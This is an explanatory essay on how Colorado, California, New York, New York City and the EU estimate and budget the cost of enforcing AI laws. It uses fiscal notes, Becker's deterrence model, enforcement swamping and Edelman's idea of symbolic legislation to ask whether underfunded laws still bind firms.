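# How legislatures estimate the cost of enforcing AI laws, and whether underfunding defeats those laws

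## What it takes to enforce an AI law, and who budgets for it

An AI law puts duties on developers, the firms that build or train an AI model or system, and on deployers, the firms and public bodies that use such a system on or for other people. Compliance cost is what these organisations spend on audits, documents and staff to obey the law. Enforcement cost is what public bodies spend to make the law effective, by paying officials to draft rules, read complaints, test systems and argue in court.

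Officials usually estimate the cost of enforcing an AI law while it is still a proposal, and a later budget determines how much the enforcer gets. People often complain that the enforcer gets too little money for the law to matter. Judging that complaint requires some knowledge of what the money has to buy.

### Six laws

Most of the evidence comes from six laws in five jurisdictions.

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act imposes duties on providers (developers), deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems, and these duties grow with the system's risk. Separate rules cover the makers of general-purpose models such as GPT-5. According to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), national market surveillance authorities check AI systems already on the market, while only the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Act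 already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

Colorado's SB 24-205 became law in May 2024. It would have required developers and deployers of AI systems that weigh heavily in important decisions about people to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and only the attorney general could have enforced it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes that the state replaced the law before it took effect.

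Colorado replaced its AI Act with SB 26-189, which became law on 14 May 2026. Developers must give deployers documentation, and deployers must tell people when an automated tool materially influences a decision about, for example, their job, home or credit. Deployers must also explain bad outcomes and offer human review. The attorney general is again the only enforcer, starting on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

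California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to frontier developers, those who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The attorney general seeks penalties through lawsuits, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

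New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) explains. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive reports under the act, and the attorney general will sue over most violations. Illinois also has a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

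New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to hire or promote. Before using a tool, they must have it audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

### From the first rule to the last check

Enforcers start by writing rules, because legislators leave some difficult terms open to interpretation. Most duties in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* depend on whether a tool "materially influences" a decision, and the bill lets the attorney general clarify by rule what that phrase covers. The attorney general must also adopt rules, by 1 January 2027, on what people are told after an adverse decision and how they can have it reviewed. Rulemaking requires public notice, written comments and at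 least one hearing.

New York City needed two rounds of drafts and hearings to write its rules on automated employment decision tools. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) published a first draft in September 2022 and held a hearing in November, then published a second draft in December and held another hearing in January 2023 (DCWP, *Notice of Adoption*, 2023). In May it held three roundtables, one each for employers, workers' advocates and the audit industry, and in June it corrected its slides to clarify when employers must give notice (DCWP, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*). A week before enforcement began in July, it published six pages of questions and answers (DCWP, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023).

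Unfinished rules can delay enforcement. On 27 April 2026 a US district court ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce SB 24-205, or any law amending it, until the attorney general had completed the rules and the court had ruled on xAI's suit. The European Commission needed a regulation on how it evaluates models and runs cases that may end in a fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), that regulation came into force on 10 August 2026, two years after the EU AI Act.

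The enforcer also needs a way to receive information. California's Office of Emergency Services must run two reporting channels. Developers and the public use one to report critical safety incidents. Large developers use the other, which is confidential, to send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Staff must review every incident report from a developer and may review those from the public. They must also restrict access to the confidential files and write an anonymised yearly report. The New York office will have much the same tasks, but its staff will probably get earlier and rougher reports, because developers there have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

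Colorado, by contrast, dropped a reporting requirement. SB 24-205 would have required developers and deployers to tell the attorney general about algorithmic discrimination within 90 days of discovering it. SB 26-189 has no such duty, so the attorney general will have to learn of violations from complaints and the department's own inquiries. This reduces the cost of handling reports but makes finding violations more expensive. For general-purpose models, the EU has an unusual additional source of information. Under European Commission rules, a panel of independent scientists can vote to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model.

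Enforcers then have to choose which cases to pursue. In Colorado, the Department of Law will review AI complaints alongside all its other complaints about deceptive trade practices and investigate as its resources allow, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026). AI cases will therefore compete with other deceptive trade cases for the same lawyers. Poor complaint handling can also weaken enforcement before any lawyer opens a file. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

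The firm under investigation holds most of the evidence in a case, so AI laws include record-keeping duties. SB 26-189 requires developers and deployers to keep records for at least three years. These can include version numbers and change logs, which help an investigator work out which version of a tool turned somebody down. Records are unlikely to be enough for investigating a general-purpose model. According to the law firm CMS, the Commission's draft evaluation rules would mean it could demand access to the model's programming interface, source code, weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and hosting infrastructure.

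Access to an AI system is of little use to a regulator without people who can test it. In the EU, market surveillance authorities may evaluate AI systems, and the European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. Other laws make firms responsible for testing. Local Law 144 requires the employer to get a bias audit done, which turns an enforcement cost into a compliance cost. California and New York make large developers assess their own models and publish summaries. This saves the government only part of the cost of enforcement, because a large developer in either state faces a penalty if it breaks its own published framework, and an official has to find out what happened inside the company to prove that it did.

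Enforcers negotiate with firms before going to court, and Colorado's statute sets the terms. If the attorney general thinks a firm can fix a violation, the firm first gets a notice and 60 days to fix it. If it doesn't, the attorney general may sue. Firms that break the law knowingly or repeatedly have no right to this grace period. The EU's process is more formal. The provider sees the Commission's preliminary findings, gets access to the file and replies in writing.

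If talks fail, the attorney general has to sue in Colorado, California and New York, though New York's new office can itself fine a large developer, after a hearing, for not filing its disclosure statement or not paying its share of the office's costs. The Commission fines model providers directly. SB 26-189, SB 53 and the RAISE Act give affected people no private right of action, meaning they can't sue under the law themselves, though California makes an exception for whistleblowing employees. Public lawyers therefore do nearly all of the enforcement work. States also need lawyers to defend these laws when firms sue, as xAI did before Colorado had enforced anything.

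Enforcement also includes checking that a firm did what it promised or what the court ordered. Colorado's attorney general, for example, must report in January 2028 and January 2029 how many firms got a 60-day grace period to fix a violation and how many of them failed to fix it. Counting the failures requires going back to the firms. The reporting requirement and the grace period both lapse after the second report.

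### Costs that stay put and costs that grow

Some of these tasks cost about the same whether a law covers ten firms or ten thousand. Rule-writing is one. Guidance, a reporting portal, secure storage, the yearly report and a minimum of technical staff are others. Reading complaints, investigating, testing, negotiating, suing and checking all grow with the number of firms, or more exactly with the number that come to the agency's notice. A crude formula for the yearly cost is

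C = F + N × s × c

where F is the fixed cost, N the number of firms the law covers, s the share of them the agency investigates in a year and c the average cost of a case. Legislators largely determine N when they define whom the law covers. Once they have also set the budget, B, the agency controls little except s, which cannot exceed (B − F) / (N × c).

Agencies tend to pay for fixed work first, so a budget cut comes out of the money for cases. If an agency has a budget of 10 and spends 6 on fixed tasks, it has 4 left for cases. If the legislature cuts the budget by a fifth, to 8, the money for cases drops by half, to 2.

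Few companies train models above 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act have mostly fixed enforcement costs, plus the chance of a rare and very expensive case. Local Law 144 and SB 26-189 cover ordinary employers, and SB 26-189 also covers lenders and landlords, so the cost of enforcing them depends on N × s. Colorado's analysts estimated only the fixed part of the cost of SB 26-189. They counted part of one lawyer's time for a single year to write the rules, and expected later complaints to add minimal workload.

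### Three estimates and a permission to spend

That estimate came in a fiscal note, the official forecast of what a bill will cost or raise for government. Legislative or budget staff write it while the legislature is considering the bill. In Colorado, the nonpartisan Legislative Council Staff write the notes, and they contacted six agencies about SB 26-189. The Congressional Budget Office does this work for the US Congress. A Colorado note measures the change from current law, not the full cost of a programme, so a bill that rewrites an existing AI law can look cheap even if nobody ever funded the old one.

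Fiscal notes also change quickly. Colorado Legislative Council Staff published the first one on SB 26-189 on 4 May 2026, marked as preliminary because of time constraints. The Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026) shows that a day later, new information from the Department of Law had cut the sum the bill needed by more than half. A revised note followed on 6 May, and the governor signed the bill on 14 May. Some notes come too late to inform a vote. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) on SB 24-205 is dated almost three months after the governor signed that bill.

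A government writes a regulatory impact assessment earlier, before it proposes a law, to compare the costs and benefits of several options. The European Commission did this for the AI Act, which it proposed in 2021. The figures are rough because nobody knows the law's final text yet. The costs to firms usually get more attention than the costs to enforcers.

The enforcing agency normally submits its budget request last, after the law has passed. The request goes to the governor or the finance ministry, who may trim it before the legislature sees it. Because the agency knows the law's final text by then, its figure ought to be the best informed of the three. But an agency that wants a bill to pass has a motive to quote a low cost for the fiscal note, and a motive to ask for more after the bill has become law.

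None of these documents authorizes spending. That takes an appropriation, the legislature's legal permission to spend a stated sum, either in the law itself or in a budget. For SB 26-189, the budget staff's analysis of 5 May was headed "Appropriation Required, Amendment in Packet". The amendment was in the bill by 7 May, when Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff wrote to the House committee. Section 4 of the act appropriates slightly less than the fiscal note's total, because Colorado pays for things like staff insurance through its general budget. The appropriation covers one fiscal year, but most of the duties have no end date.

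A legislature can also create a duty and appropriate nothing for it. In SB 53, the section on CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, "shall become operative only upon an appropriation", but the sections on incident reports have no such condition. The Office of Emergency Services must build its reporting channels and review the reports even if it gets no new money, in which case it has to absorb the cost using its existing staff and funds.

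## What "underfunded" and "binding" mean, and the argument that links them

If California's Office of Emergency Services gets no new money for its incident reports, whether SB 53 is underfunded depends on what its funding is compared with. Critics of small budgets use at least three different comparisons and don't always say which.

### Three kinds of shortfall

An agency has a shortfall against the estimate when it receives less than the official forecast of its needs. Anyone can check this by subtracting the appropriation in the budget from the estimate in the fiscal note, but the result can mislead. For example, the small gap between the fiscal note and the appropriation for SB 26-189 costs Colorado's Department of Law nothing.

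An agency is underfunded relative to its duties when it lacks the money to carry out the tasks the statute gives it. The signs are late rules, unread incident reports and a yearly report that is never published.

A shortfall against deterrence means enforcement is too rare or too weak to make breaking the law unprofitable on average. This depends on what firms save by breaking the law as much as on what the agency spends. Fiscal notes cover only the state's own staff and costs, so legislators can't use them to tell whether this shortfall exists.

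Each can occur without the others. Suppose an estimate assumes 300 complaints and three investigators, but the legislature pays for two investigators and only 100 complaints arrive. The agency received less than the estimate and still did all its work. The opposite could happen in Colorado. If writing the rules for SB 26-189 takes two lawyers instead of the part of one lawyer's time that the estimate assumed, the department will have received every dollar in the estimate and will still miss its deadline of 1 January 2027. Employers might obey the law anyway because they fear being the first defendant.

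Deterrence can fail even when the agency is fully funded and does everything the statute requires, because these statutes don't require anybody to sue. Colorado's attorney general must write rules and track grace periods but may choose whether to bring a case, so an attorney general who never sued could still complete every mandatory task.

Surveys of AI laws rarely help to detect any of this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records which bodies exist and what mandates they hold, but not whether they have the staff, money or technical skill to use them. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation laws around the world, has the same gap, and it warns that the enforcement it records may cluster in countries that report more of it. So neither a list of legal powers nor a count of cases is a good measure of capacity.

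### When a law binds

An obligation binds a firm if the firm behaves differently because of it. This is separate from whether an agency enforces the obligation and whether the firm complies with it.

SB 53 shows how a firm can comply with a rule that doesn't bind it. The AI company Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier developers were already doing, such as publishing safety frameworks. If that is accurate, these firms comply with the publishing rules, but the rules don't currently bind them. Anthropic later added that the law stops developers from quietly dropping these commitments once models get more capable or competition gets fiercer. On that account, the rules start to bind a firm when it would otherwise have stopped following them. A compliance rate can't test this claim about motives. Nobody can observe what Anthropic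 would have done without the law, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in describing itself as already compliant.

A law can also bind when its enforcer brings no cases, if every firm obeys because it expects a penalty. Conversely, an agency can fine a few firms every year under a law that changes almost nothing, because everyone treats the fines as a business expense.

Some firms will change their behaviour to avoid a law's requirements instead of complying with them. An employer in Colorado might stop using a hiring tool, or rearrange the work so that the tool no longer "materially influences" the decision. SB 26-189 would still have bound that employer, because it changed what the employer did, though perhaps not in a way its sponsors wanted.

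### When breaking the law pays

The usual account of why enforcement matters comes from the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a paper that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that people break a law when they expect more from breaking it than from the alternatives. The expected value of a violation is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from violating, p the chance of being caught and penalised, f the penalty, and U how much the violator values each amount of money. If a firm cares only about the average result in money, U drops out and the formula reduces to Y − p × f. Let g be what the firm saves by not complying, so that it would earn Y − g by obeying. It then complies when

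p × f > g

This is the deterrence condition. The agency's budget enters it only through p.

The numbers in this example are invented. An agency has eight staff, and a case takes two person-years, so the agency handles four cases a year. It picks firms at random, every case against a violator succeeds, and the penalty is $1 million. The agency enforces either a law that covers five developers, each of which saves $500,000 a year by not complying, or a law that covers 10,000 deployers, each of which saves $20,000 a year.

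| | 5 developers | 10,000 deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a case | 0.8 | 0.0004 |
| Expected cost of violating | $800,000 | $400 |
| Saving from violating | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| Penalty above which violating stops paying | $625,000 | $50 million |
| Staff above which violating stops paying, at a $1 million penalty | 5 | 400 |

Eight people are more than enough to enforce one law but only a fiftieth of the staff needed to enforce the other. We can therefore infer little about deterrence from a headcount until we know how many firms the law covers.

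The figures in the developers' column depend heavily on how much staff time a case takes. A large AI company can afford to contest everything, and if one case took 20 person-years, the agency could bring only two every five years. The chance of a case would fall to 0.08 and the expected cost of violating to $80,000, well below the saving. Laws for frontier developers therefore avoid the problem of numbers only if the staff time per case stays low enough.

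Becker saw that the state might save money by raising penalties instead of hiring people. If only the product p × f matters, the state can let p fall towards zero and raise f to compensate. In the example, that means a $50 million penalty for a deployer that saved $20,000. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are harsh. A firm also can't pay more than it owns, and many statutes cap the fine. With a fixed cap, the state can change only the probability of detection. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, similarly conclude that under India's 2023 data protection law, whose penalties have fixed caps, the probability of detection matters more than the size of the penalty.

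In Becker's model, that conclusion holds only for violators who like risk. Violators who dislike risk respond more to the penalty, and for risk-neutral violators, equal percentage changes in p or f have the same effect. A small landlord who could not survive one fine might therefore obey even though p × f is smaller than g. The deterrence condition is a baseline for firms that weigh only money, and Becker also allowed for other influences, including how law-abiding people are.

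Becker asked how many offences society should permit to minimise the sum of the harm from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the social cost of punishing them. His target was not zero violations, so an agency that lets some violations go may have the right budget.

### Enforcement swamping

The table assumes that the agency picks deployers at random, but a real agency would follow complaints. Suppose, generously, that complaints always lead it to a violator. If there are V violators, each expects to pay $4 million ÷ V from the agency's four cases. When V is below 200, that is more than the $20,000 a deployer saves by violating, so complying is cheaper. Above 200, violating saves money, so more deployers stop complying. That lowers each violator's expected penalty further, and the process continues until nearly all deployers have stopped complying.

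This is enforcement swamping. In *When Brute Force Fails*, a study of crime control for the US Department of Justice, Mark Kleiman (2005) described how the same population with the same enforcement budget can end up in either of two stable states. Because the capacity to punish is fixed, each offence carries a high risk of punishment when offences are rare, which keeps them rare, and a lower risk when they are common, which keeps them common.

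*The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003) models a version of the argument for regulated firms. In its example, complying costs each of 1,000 firms $20,000, and every dollar the regulator spends on a case adds two dollars to the penalty, up to a legal maximum. If all the firms comply, a budget of just over $10,000 is enough to keep them complying, because the regulator could spend all of it on a single violator, whose penalty would then exceed $20,000. The regulator doesn't have to spend the money while everyone complies. If all the firms violate, the regulator has to divide its budget among 1,000 cases, and it needs more than $10 million to make compliance cheaper than violation.

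So restoring compliance costs a thousand times as much as keeping it. New AI laws ought to worry about this, because many firms will not have done what the law requires when it takes effect. An agency that begins with few compliant firms faces the expensive version of the problem in its first year, when much of its money goes on writing rules. (Firms could still start out obedient if they expect others to obey. The model doesn't determine what they expect of a brand new law.)

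Nyborg and Telle also account for accidental violations. Suppose each firm that intends to comply has a 0.8% chance of accidentally violating the law in a given year, and the regulator has $100,000. On average, eight firms do so each year, and the regulator can handle up to ten. The chance of more than ten in a year is 18%, so the regulator will probably lose control within a few years. If it instead warns violators and prosecutes only those that don't fix the problem, that chance becomes negligible.

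Colorado's 60-day notice works like such a warning, so the grace period may look like a concession to business but might also protect a small budget. In the model, though, the regulator inspects every firm every year and never misses a violation. Nyborg and Telle caution that warnings may be less useful where detecting violations is the main difficulty, as it may well be in Colorado.

Kleiman thought an enforcer could sometimes escape swamping without any new money. His 2009 post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, explains how. Obeying a rule costs Al and Bob $10 each, the penalty for violating it is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both violate, each has an even chance of punishment and expects to lose only $7.50, so both violate. Now the enforcer announces that it will punish Al if both violate. Al complies,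 since he would certainly pay $15 otherwise. That leaves Bob as the only possible violator, so he complies too. Nobody violates the rule or is punished, and the enforcer's capacity hasn't changed.

In principle the strategy works for any number of people, as long as nobody wants to be the first violator. An agency enforcing an AI law could announce that it will start with the largest employers or the makers of the most widely used hiring tools, and move down the list as they comply. But it would have to know who was violating the law. The enforcer in Kleiman's game sees every violation, while a rejected applicant often doesn't know what a hiring tool did.

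### The argument in four premises

*Regulating AI Agents* is a recent example of the worry about money. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the EU AI Act's enforcement ultimately depends on the capacity of the authorities in Brussels and the member states. It adds that the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models doubted that the EU had the resources to enforce its rules. Written out in full, the argument that underfunded AI laws do not bind has four premises:

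1. Official estimates of the cost of enforcing AI laws are too low.
2. Budgets determine how much enforcement happens.
3. Enforcement determines whether firms comply.
4. Nothing else substitutes for public money.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the premise that estimates are too low. Low estimates are one explanation for why agencies are short of money, but agencies could also be short because legislatures ignored good estimates. The conclusion does depend on each of the other three premises, and all three are matters of degree. For example, cutting an agency's budget by a fifth might halve its cases if fixed costs take up much of the budget, or hardly reduce them if the agency drops its least useful work.

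The main objection to the premise about estimates is that an estimate is too low only relative to some level of enforcement, and a fiscal note may accurately forecast the modest enforcement legislators had in mind. If Becker is right that the best number of violations is above zero, a modest level might even be the right one.

An enforcer's priorities can affect enforcement even when its budget doesn't change. In Kleiman's game, capacity stays the same throughout, but violations fall from two to none because the enforcer chooses an order of priority. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* reports that South Korean police apprehended more people under misinformation law in 2024, the year the country set up a dedicated police task force. This is weaker evidence for the effect of priorities alone, because a task force also commits staff. A change of priorities usually moves money around even when the total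 stays the same.

Environmental regulation presents a well-known puzzle for the idea that compliance depends on enforcement. Penalties are limited, yet most firms still seem to comply, as Gray and Shadbegian (2005) observe in a study of paper mills. Researchers outside economics credit social norms and corporate culture. The psychologist Tom Tyler's theory, summarized in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), is that people obey mainly because they regard the authority as legitimate. In *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, Nyborg and Telle (2006) think the puzzle is smaller than it looks, because minor violations in Norway were common and enforcement against them was lax.

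Fees from regulated firms, private lawsuits and the fear of bad publicity can substitute for public money, because they can all put pressure on a firm at little cost to the public budget. New York will charge large developers for part of the cost of its new office, so the office's public money won't come only from taxes.

### Underfunding on purpose

In all four premises, thin funding is a mistake or a misfortune. But the political scientist Murray Edelman thought legislatures often pass regulatory laws to reassure the public. His *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) distinguishes an interest in resources, meaning goods or freedom to act, from an interest in symbols that a threat is under control. A worried public may be satisfied with the symbols, while organised groups that know exactly what they want go after the resources.

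*The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (Edelman 1973) applied this to pollution laws. Edelman wrote that people who feared ecological catastrophe felt victorious when a law passed, though it was usually far from clear that the law came with "the money or the will" to enforce it against powerful polluters. Ambiguity adds to this effect because few voters can tell which standards actually protect them. His 1964 book, in a passage reprinted by the economics site Econlib, argues that the provisions of regulatory statutes that matter least for who gets what have historically received the most publicity.

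Edelman did not think this required a conspiracy. He thought the most powerful symbols come from people who believe in them. He also did not think all policy is symbolic. A neighbourhood that wants a traffic light, for example, knows whether it got one. AI laws look more like pollution laws than traffic lights in this respect, since someone turned down by an algorithm can seldom tell whether the law made any difference.

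The evidence from the six AI laws is mixed so far. California's legislature knowingly promised a public computing cluster in SB 53 without funding it, a choice that is clear from the statute's text. Colorado's case looks more like haste. Its legislature amended SB 26-189 to include the money, a step that legislators who wanted only a gesture could have skipped.

xAI's lawsuit is evidence too, because companies don't usually pay lawyers to fight a law that they expect to have no effect. The company might still have feared what a later, better funded attorney general would do with SB 24-205. A symbolic law stays on the books, and a future legislature can fund it without having to pass it again.

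If Edelman's account fits a particular law, the usual remedies, such as better cost forecasts, will not help much, because legislators who want reassurance more than enforcement are not underfunding the law by mistake. An accurate estimate might even hurt the law's chances, since a bill with a large price is harder to pass. But it could make the choice visible by putting on record how much enforcement would cost before legislators decide not to pay for it.

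## Fiscal notes that assume firms will comply: Colorado, Texas and the US Congress

When Colorado's legislators passed SB 24-205, the state's first AI law, in May 2024, the official estimate put the new cost of enforcing it at zero. That figure followed from the analysts' method, which produces a zero when a bill allows an attorney general to enforce it but doesn't require any particular amount of enforcement, and when the analysts expect few firms to break it.

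### How analysts build a fiscal note

A fiscal note estimates only how much a bill would change costs from current law. So if a department already reviews consumer complaints, the note for a bill that creates a new kind of complaint includes only the cost of the extra complaints.

Analysts estimate the cost of the change by asking agencies how much staff time each new task would take and multiplying that time by a salary. They measure staff time in full-time equivalents (FTE), where 1 FTE is one employee working full time for a year. In the first note on SB 26-189, for example, Colorado Legislative Council Staff estimated that writing the rules would take 0.8 FTE of an assistant attorney general's time and cost $92,379, or about $115,500 per full-time lawyer per year. Adding $8,024 for equipment and running costs and $20,193 for centrally paid items brought the total to $120,596.

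The analysts leave out whatever they can't forecast, most often fines. Colorado's consumer protection law allows a penalty of up to $20,000 for each violation, but the fiscal notes on the state's two AI laws don't estimate the income from these penalties.

A bill's estimated cost depends heavily on whether it requires an action or only allows it. The analysts included no money for rulemaking under SB 24-205, where the attorney general *may* adopt rules, but they did estimate its cost under SB 26-189, where the attorney general *must* adopt them. Neither fiscal note includes money for investigations or lawsuits, because neither law requires them.

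### Zero for Colorado's first AI law

Colorado Legislative Council Staff wrote in their final fiscal note on SB 24-205, dated August 2024, that the act required no appropriation. They expected the Department of Law, the attorney general's office, to receive a few more complaints and some reports from developers about discrimination, and to handle any investigations with its existing resources.

That is an absorbed cost. It doesn't appear in the budget, but a lawyer who reads an AI complaint has less time for other complaints.

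In the passage on the trial courts, the analysts assumed that developers and deployers "will abide by the law" and that few new cases would follow, so the courts needed no money either. The *Revised Fiscal Note* (2024) included the same assumption on 4 May, when the bill was still in the House, so legislators could read it before the governor signed.

Only one department openly disagreed. The Judicial Department, which runs Colorado's courts and probation service, estimated that it would need $673,957 and 7.6 FTE in the first year and $650,241 and 7.3 FTE in the second, with most of the staff in probation. It read the bill as covering any work that an electronic system completes without a human, which would require documents and risk assessments for a great many routine processes. It also expected people to appeal decisions, and probation staff to handle the appeals.

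The analysts overruled the department because they thought that the bill defined "artificial intelligence system" more narrowly than the department had assumed, and that agencies had until 2026 to review their systems and ask for money in the normal way. The May version doesn't mention the dispute, perhaps because the department hadn't sent its figures yet.

The courts asked for money to comply with the law, because the probation service would have been a deployer with the same sort of duties as a bank or an employer. Their request is therefore not evidence that the state refused to pay for enforcement. The Department of Law would have done the enforcing, and the note does not list it among the departments that disagreed, so it presumably accepted that it could absorb the work.

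The courts turned out to be partly right. They had asked for 7.0 full-time equivalent staff, and in 2025 the Joint Budget Committee, the legislators who draft Colorado's budget, gave them 0.5 because the probation service's case management system assigns a risk score to people on probation.

### What repeal would have saved

In August 2025 some legislators tried to repeal the act before its duties began, but a Senate committee killed their bill. The bill's estimated savings are a useful check on what the state was spending. According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-008 Fiscal Note* (2025), repeal would have saved $66,745 and 0.5 FTE a year, all from the probation post.

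The Department of Law would no longer have had to take AI complaints, write rules or receive reports from developers. Dropping these duties would have saved nothing on the state's books, because the department had received no money to carry them out.

Other bills got much the same treatment. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008 Fiscal Note* (2025) listed no cost for a failed attempt to postpone the act until October 2026. Earlier that year, SB 25-318 would have delayed most of the duties and ended the requirement that deployers report discrimination to the Department of Law. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318 Fiscal Note* (2025) estimated that the bill would reduce the department's workload minimally.

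The notes from the August 2025 special session also carried forward the first estimate of zero. To measure a change from current law, analysts need a figure for what current law costs. They used that year's budget, assuming the legislature had approved the amount needed to begin implementing SB 24-205. It had approved nothing for the Department of Law, so the analysts assumed the department needed nothing. They used the next year's budget as the baseline for SB 26-189 in the same way. This method treats a budget based on an estimate of zero as evidence that zero was enough.

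This convention can be sensible. Without it, every agency could use each new bill to reopen its whole budget, and analysts with only a few days would have to settle arguments that the budget committee should settle. But it means a later note can't reveal an earlier underestimate.

### $46,190 for the second

In the revised note for SB 26-189, Colorado Legislative Council Staff cut the lawyer's time from 0.8 to 0.4 FTE, and the estimated cost fell to $56,286. The act appropriates $46,190 of that. Colorado's budget year starts in July and the rules were due on 1 January, so 0.4 FTE amounts to one lawyer working four days a week for six months. In both versions, the analysts said the rulemaking was likely to be "extensive".

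The estimate for the following year is $0 and 0.0 FTE, because the analysts expected the department to absorb both the complaints and its yearly reports to the legislature. The sentence about developers and deployers abiding by the law appears again verbatim.

The 2026 note also explains why the 2024 note gave agencies no resources. The analysts had assumed that SB 24-205 didn't apply to any existing state computer system, since most of those systems follow human-written rules and don't use generative AI. Then software companies added generative AI to ordinary office products, and the state's Office of Information Technology had to catalogue those products and assess their risks.

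This is a candid account of how a forecast went wrong in two years, but it covers only the state's own use of AI. The Department of Law's job was to police private firms, whatever software the state used. The estimate of zero cost for the department assumed that it could absorb the work, and the 2026 note doesn't revisit that assumption.

By the autumn, the rulemaking had gone through at least two rounds of comments. The department published interim draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The same package implements a separate law on chatbots, so an outsider can't tell how much of the lawyer's time each law took. According to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the department told businesses that, while they came into compliance, the attorney general would focus on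 "egregious and intentional violations".

Crenshaw objected that this promise doesn't bind the attorney general later and that the department hadn't defined the terms. The promise also weakens deterrence, because a firm that breaks the law through neglect now knows it has almost no chance of facing a case for a while. The forecast of minimal extra work may therefore come true because the department has chosen to do little extra work.

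### Why nobody enforced SB 24-205

We cannot know whether firms would have complied with Colorado's first AI law, because its duties never began. The act took effect on 17 May 2024, according to its final fiscal note, but developers and deployers had until 1 February 2026 to comply. In August 2025 the legislature moved that deadline to 30 June 2026, and a replacement act became law about six weeks before the new deadline. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the old act as "never implemented".

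By then the court order in xAI's suit had stopped enforcement. The company sued on 9 April 2026, and on 24 April the US Department of Justice moved to join the suit on its side. The same day, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines and temporarily halt enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

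Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April. His order protects firms from penalties and investigation for anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The order also covers later amendments, so the analysts wrote in May that the timing of enforcement under SB 26-189 would depend on the courts.

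Money played at most a small part in this, and the attorney general might well have done the same with more lawyers. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes the joint motion, in which Weiser promised not to write rules until the legislative session ended, because legislators were trying to amend the act, and not to enforce the act until the rules were finished.

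Still, the missing rules were now one of the obstacles to enforcing the act. Two years earlier, the analysts had treated those rules as optional and left them out of their cost estimate.

### Is it reasonable to assume compliance?

Colorado's analysts don't explain why they assume firms will comply, but they may have several reasons. They have no data on how often firms would break a proposed law. Most firms obey most laws, so the assumption probably causes only a small error for an ordinary bill. Analysts who forecast violations would also have to forecast fines, which might cover part of the cost of pursuing the violations.

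The assumption looks weakest in the treatment of fines. The analysts declined to estimate penalties partly because of "uncertainty about the number of cases" the attorney general might bring, but a few paragraphs later they assumed there would be so few cases that the courts needed no money. Perhaps they thought a handful of cases was likely and a few large ones were possible. If so, a large case, such as a long fight with a rich developer, could strain the department's budget as well as bring in income, but the notes mention only the income.

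There is still a good argument for leaving fines out of fiscal notes. If legislators counted on income from penalties, the attorney general would be under pressure to collect it.

The assumption is also at least partly circular. Some firms comply because they expect enforcement, and their expected compliance then becomes a reason to budget nothing for enforcement. In Nyborg and Telle's model, a regulator can keep every firm compliant by holding money it never has to spend. An estimate of expected spending would be zero for that regulator and for one with no reserve, even though the second regulator's firms would soon stop complying.

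If employers don't comply, Colorado would have to enforce its AI law with the Department of Law's existing staff, who also handle every other kind of deceptive trade practice. The threat of enforcement may be enough to deter one employer, but it is less credible if hundreds ignore the law at once.

The zero estimate for the Department of Law depends more on the department's freedom to decline complaints than on the assumption that firms will comply. The department ranks its investigations "within the overall number of deceptive trade practice complaints and available resources", so it can receive any number of complaints and decline to pursue most of them. Even if the analysts had assumed that a tenth of all deployers would break the law, the estimate could still have been zero.

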